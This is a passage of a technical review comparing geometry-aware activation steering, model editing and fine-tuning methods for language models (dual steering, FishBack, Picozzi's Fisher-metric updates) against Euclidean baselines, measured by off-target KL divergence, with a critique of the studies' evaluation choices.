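and move a fixed distance along v. In a direction where H has variance λ, this divides the component of β by λ + α. If λ is much larger than α, the constant makes little difference. If λ is much smaller, the divisor is practically α whatever λ is, as it would be under a Euclidean metric. When one token has nearly all the probability, H almost vanishes and the whole step points along β. Dual steering from a very confident prediction therefore begins as Euclidean steering, and H takes over once other tokens have gained some probability. Park and colleagues set α to 0.005. For two tokens whose unembedding vectors are a distance of one apart, the variance falls below this value once one token has more than about 99.5% of the probability.

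Their measurements fit this description. The change in dual coordinates was poorly aligned with β at first, became better aligned over the first few steps, and then less aligned as the path again approached the edge of the permitted region. Euclidean paths went through the interior of the region, where irrelevant tokens have appreciable probability.

### Results at the final layer

Park and colleagues tested dual steering on the final hidden states that Gemma-3-4B produced on web text. They used more than 300 word pairs to define the concepts, which included three verb endings and the change from English to French. In every context, the three most probable next tokens belonged to the same side of the concept's pairs and together had at least 70% of the probability. Their probes were the difference between the two groups' average hidden states and the difference between the groups' average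 dual coordinates.

Both methods brought the concept probability close to one. The researchers stopped each run at 0.9999 because beyond that point a single token usually took nearly all the probability. They tracked the total probability of the pairs and, after merging each pair into one outcome, the KL divergence and changes in ranking. Dual steering generally did better on all three. In a sentence ending in "taxpayers to build and", it shifted probability from "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates", while Euclidean steering shifted much of the probability to unrelated words such as "to" along the way.

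The results were similar for MetaCLIP-2, a model that matches images with captions. The caption's vector served as the hidden state, and the image vectors served as the unembedding vectors. Steering "a photo of one cat" towards dogs should shift probability from a picture of a cat and a bicycle to one of a dog and a bicycle. A picture of both a cat and a dog has no counterpart, so its probability should stay the same. Euclidean steering instead made the cat-and-dog picture the top result partway through. This resembles the AND-like behaviour of straight lines between hidden states, because the picture suits both captions.

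Euclidean steering did well when the total probability of the pairs stayed nearly constant. This can happen when the pairs start with almost all the probability and the steering direction favours paired words over neutral ones. It happened often when the direction was the difference between average hidden states. The KL divergence was then low for several concepts, although the ranking of other outcomes could still shift. These results support the objection to mixing two kinds of object, because the Euclidean method worked better when the steering vector was an actual displacement.

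### Steering at earlier layers

At an intermediate layer, the relevant metric is G. *FishBack* uses the Jacobian J to map the probe β back to the chosen layer as q = Jᵀβ. It then computes (G + αI)⁻¹q, with α set to the median positive eigenvalue of G, and repeats the calculation over 30 steps. On GPT-2-small, it recomputes the Jacobian at every step. On Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, it keeps the original Jacobian because recomputing an approximate one took about 30 times as long and gave worse results.

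The comparison covered three verb changes, from "run" to "runs", "running" or "ran". Each method was used to bring the concept probability, which is the target forms' share of the combined probability of the original and target forms, to 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. A search along each method's path found the point where it reached each value exactly, so side effects were compared at the same concept probability. The comparison used 50 contexts per concept and layer for GPT-2-small and Llama, and 100 for Qwen.

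Of the five established methods, CAA and ActAdd both add a difference between hidden states, which CAA averages over many prompts and ActAdd takes from a single pair. ITI uses probes on attention heads, ReFT learns the intervention by training, and Representation Surgery fits a linear map with a shift. The table gives the median ratio of each method's off-target KL divergence to *FishBack*'s, excluding the deepest layer tested in each of the larger models.

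| Comparison | GPT-2-small | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAA | 1.42 | 2.22 | 1.77 |
| ActAdd | 6.52 | 3.50 | 2.93 |
| ITI | 2.01 | 3.08 | 3.61 |
| ReFT | 2.67 | 2.20 | 1.93 |
| Representation Surgery | 1.97 | 2.75 | 2.11 |
| Same method with G replaced by the identity | 1.30 | 1.79 | 2.45 |
| Best of the five in each case | 1.25 | 1.64 | 1.49 |

The row that replaces G with the identity is the most informative because both versions use the same probe and recalculate q for each prompt as they go, whereas the established methods differ from *FishBack* in more than the metric. On GPT-2-small, ActAdd caused 6.5 times as much off-target divergence as *FishBack*, but changing the metric alone accounted for a factor of only 1.3. Much of the advantage over ActAdd therefore probably comes from adapting the direction to each prompt. The two ratios cover different sets of cases, so dividing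 one by the other would not measure this effect exactly.

The Jacobian matters as well as the output metric. Using H at an intermediate layer without pulling it back through the Jacobian caused 1.4 to 2.7 times as much off-target divergence as using G on GPT-2-small, and 1.4 to 3.6 times as much on Qwen. On Llama, the difference between H and G was not significant. On both larger models, H did no better than the identity.

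*FishBack* measures off-target change by removing the concept's words from the distribution, rescaling the remaining probabilities to sum to one, and comparing them before and after steering. This does not count any probability that moves between the concept's words and the rest of the vocabulary. In the "father" example, "friend" is the only word outside the concept, so the score would be zero even for the Euclidean step that doubled its probability.

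*FishBack* defends this measure by arguing that it dominates the full off-target divergence when the concept's words have a small share of the probability, and states that they do in its contexts. But its selection rule required three of these words to have at least 70% of the probability together. By the paper's own formula, the measure's weight in the full divergence is then at most 0.3.

The direction *FishBack* applies also differs from the one given by its theorem. To guarantee progress towards the target, it fixes the cosine between the step and q at 0.3 on GPT-2-small and 0.5 (an angle of 60°) on the larger models. On the larger models, the directions that solved the regularised equation were typically about 30° to 47° from q, so the method turned further from q than the solution required. This can cause larger off-target changes than the Euclidean step. In the "father" example, an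 angle of 60° would cut the probability of "friend" from 0.20 to 0.02, with an off-target divergence of 0.33 nats, compared with 0.12 for the Euclidean step.

At the deepest layers tested in the larger models, about three quarters of the way through, the advantage largely disappeared. Across the three concepts and all the alternative methods, only one of 18 comparisons was significant on Llama and two of 18 on Qwen. *FishBack* attributes this to a less uneven metric, which leaves less to gain from correcting the direction. That could explain the result on Qwen, where the ratio of the largest to the smallest retained eigenvalue fell from 120,000 at the earliest layer to 2,900 at the deepest. It does not explain the result on Llama, where the ratio was about 4,000 at both the middle and the deepest layer but the number of significant comparisons fell from ten to one. The fixed angle may be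 part of the reason, since the solutions were closest to q at the deepest layers, so the method overshot them most there. Comparing the unmodified solution with the fixed-angle version at these layers would test this.

### Predicting the saving

For a small change in the score, the KL divergence of the Euclidean step divided by that of the G-based step is

(qᵀGq)(qᵀG⁻¹q)/‖q‖⁴.

This ratio is never less than one. It equals one if q is an eigenvector of G, because the two steps are then identical. In the "father" example, the ratio is 1.6 for a very small step but only 0.56/0.44, or about 1.3, for the full change.

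Picozzi calculated a version of this ratio that allows for regularisation and compared it with 3,515 measurements across 11 models, three objectives and three depths. The median ratio of measured to predicted values was 0.97. Agreement was worse for larger interventions, with the average falling from 0.92 for the smallest to 0.76 for the largest. The Euclidean step caused on average about 12 times as much divergence as the G-based step a quarter of the way through the network, and 6.6 times as much at three quarters.

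These reductions are much larger than those in the *FishBack* ablation, but the interventions were also smaller. In a further test, Picozzi recomputed both directions after every step, up to a total change of 0.4 in the objective. The G-based paths accumulated 11 to 127 times less KL divergence than the Euclidean ones. For a single pair of words, a change of 0.4 multiplies the odds by about 1.5, whereas raising a concept probability from 0.3 to 0.9, the range of the *FishBack* targets, multiplies the odds by 21.

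Picozzi also steered two instruction-tuned Qwen models with 1.5 and 1.8 billion parameters, using 12 prompts per objective. At equal average effect, the G-based steps caused 8 to 74 times less off-target divergence when reducing sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), 30 to 190 times less when making true statements about capital cities more likely, and 4 to 550 times less when changing writing style. A test with 20 multiple-choice questions found no difference between the methods. Each question is worth five percentage points, so the test might miss real damage, but it provides no evidence that the large difference in KL divergence affected what the models could do.

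### Updates for new prompts

The methods so far calculate a new direction for every prompt, which is slow. Picozzi tested whether one vector could work on many prompts. Picozzi averaged the gradient of the objective over four donor prompts and averaged G over four reference prompts, whose predictions the update was meant to preserve, then added the resulting vector to the hidden states of eight new prompts. The objectives were preferring true statements and avoiding sycophancy, and the models had between 410 million and 1.5 billion parameters.

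The average effect on the new prompts was in the intended direction in all 24 combinations of model, objective and strength. When the effect on the donor prompts was equal, Euclidean updates changed the predictions for the reference texts 2.9 to 6.3 times as much, measured by KL divergence. Updates that used G from the donor prompts changed them at least 2.1 times as much. G therefore varies enough between prompts that the choice of prompts to average over matters, but an average over only four can be useful.

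This is limited evidence of general protection, because Picozzi measured side effects on the same four reference prompts and continuations used to compute the metric. The methods also had equal effects only on the donor prompts. If the G-based update had less effect on new prompts, its smaller side effects might partly reflect a weaker intervention. The changes were also small. The largest donor effect was 0.2 nats, and the smallest average effect on new prompts was 0.013 nats.

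### Editing and fine-tuning

Editing a fact means making a model give a new answer to a question such as where a person was born. Picozzi made 30 such edits in GPT-2, each with one fixed vector that raised the log-odds of the new answer by 5. Euclidean vectors caused more divergence among the other tokens than G-based ones in all 30 cases, by a factor of 10.6 overall (95% interval 8.5 to 13.4). Both versions used the same rule to decide which prompts to edit, so the comparison isolates the effect of the metric.

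In a separate test on GPT-2-XL, the G-based editor scored 100 on a standard benchmark, compared with 86 for ROME, a well-known editing method. Picozzi does not treat these scores as a controlled ranking because the two methods apply edits differently. The G-based editor calculated each edit when a question arrived, but only if the question named the relevant subject, and left the model unchanged otherwise. ROME alters the model permanently and did not check the subject first.

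A metric based on output change can also determine how to update the weights during fine-tuning. Picozzi tested this with LoRA, which trains small additional matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. On Pythia-410M, ordinary training with the Adam optimiser caused 60 to 250 times as much off-target change as the metric-based method for the same gain on the training task. On Pythia-70M, a tuned version of Adam that also penalised KL divergence from the original model caused only 1.57 times as much divergence on 16 held-out prompts, averaged over the range of gains. The two experiments used different models and settings, but the contrast suggests that a simple penalty could provide most of the benefit. Picozzi also measured performance on other tasks and found no support for a broader claim about preserving a model's abilities.

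### Lower divergence and better control

All three studies judge success mainly by KL divergence, the quantity their methods try to minimise. *FishBack* argues that this is less circular than it looks. Its theory already guarantees that, for small steps, the direction based on G never causes more total divergence than the Euclidean one. The experiments test whether the advantage holds at practical step sizes and whether it appears in the off-target part of the divergence. *FishBack* also argues that three concepts are enough, because more concepts could not change the guarantee.

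That reply gives a reasonable argument that an advantage exists, but not for how large it is. The size depends on the direction of q relative to the eigenvectors of G, and therefore on the concept. Verb endings are also an unusually favourable case, because each verb has a clear counterpart and the change appears in a single token. Honesty and politeness have neither property. Ratios can also exaggerate practical importance. For example, reducing a divergence from 0.001 to 0.00001 nats is a hundredfold improvement, but no reader would notice the difference.

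Another weakness is that matched comparisons leave out cases where a method misses its target. At layer 3 of GPT-2-small, ActAdd reached only 13% of its targets and CAA 67%. *FishBack* notes that the comparison with ActAdd covers the cases where ActAdd was competitive, so the exclusions probably make the weaker methods look better than they are. The effect on the ablation is harder to judge. On Qwen's early and middle layers, the version without G reached only 23% to 36% of its targets, while the full method reached 68% to 75%. The ratio of 2.45 therefore describes a minority of cases. The low success rate is surprising, since moving along q raises the score faster than any other small step of the same length. *FishBack* explains that this version moved too slowly to reach the higher targets in 30 steps, which suggests that the step sizes may not have been equally well tuned.

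The experiments also provide little evidence about long replies. Park and colleagues and *FishBack* measured the next-token distribution. Picozzi included longer continuations, but the model read a fixed text instead of writing its own. When a model writes its own reply, one different word early on can change everything after it. A more demanding test would have steered models write whole replies, and readers who do not know which method was used would rate the strength of the concept and the quality of the text. Missed targets would count as failures. The test should also include steering with a single fixed metric and steering along a fitted surface, since none of the three studies compared its method with either.
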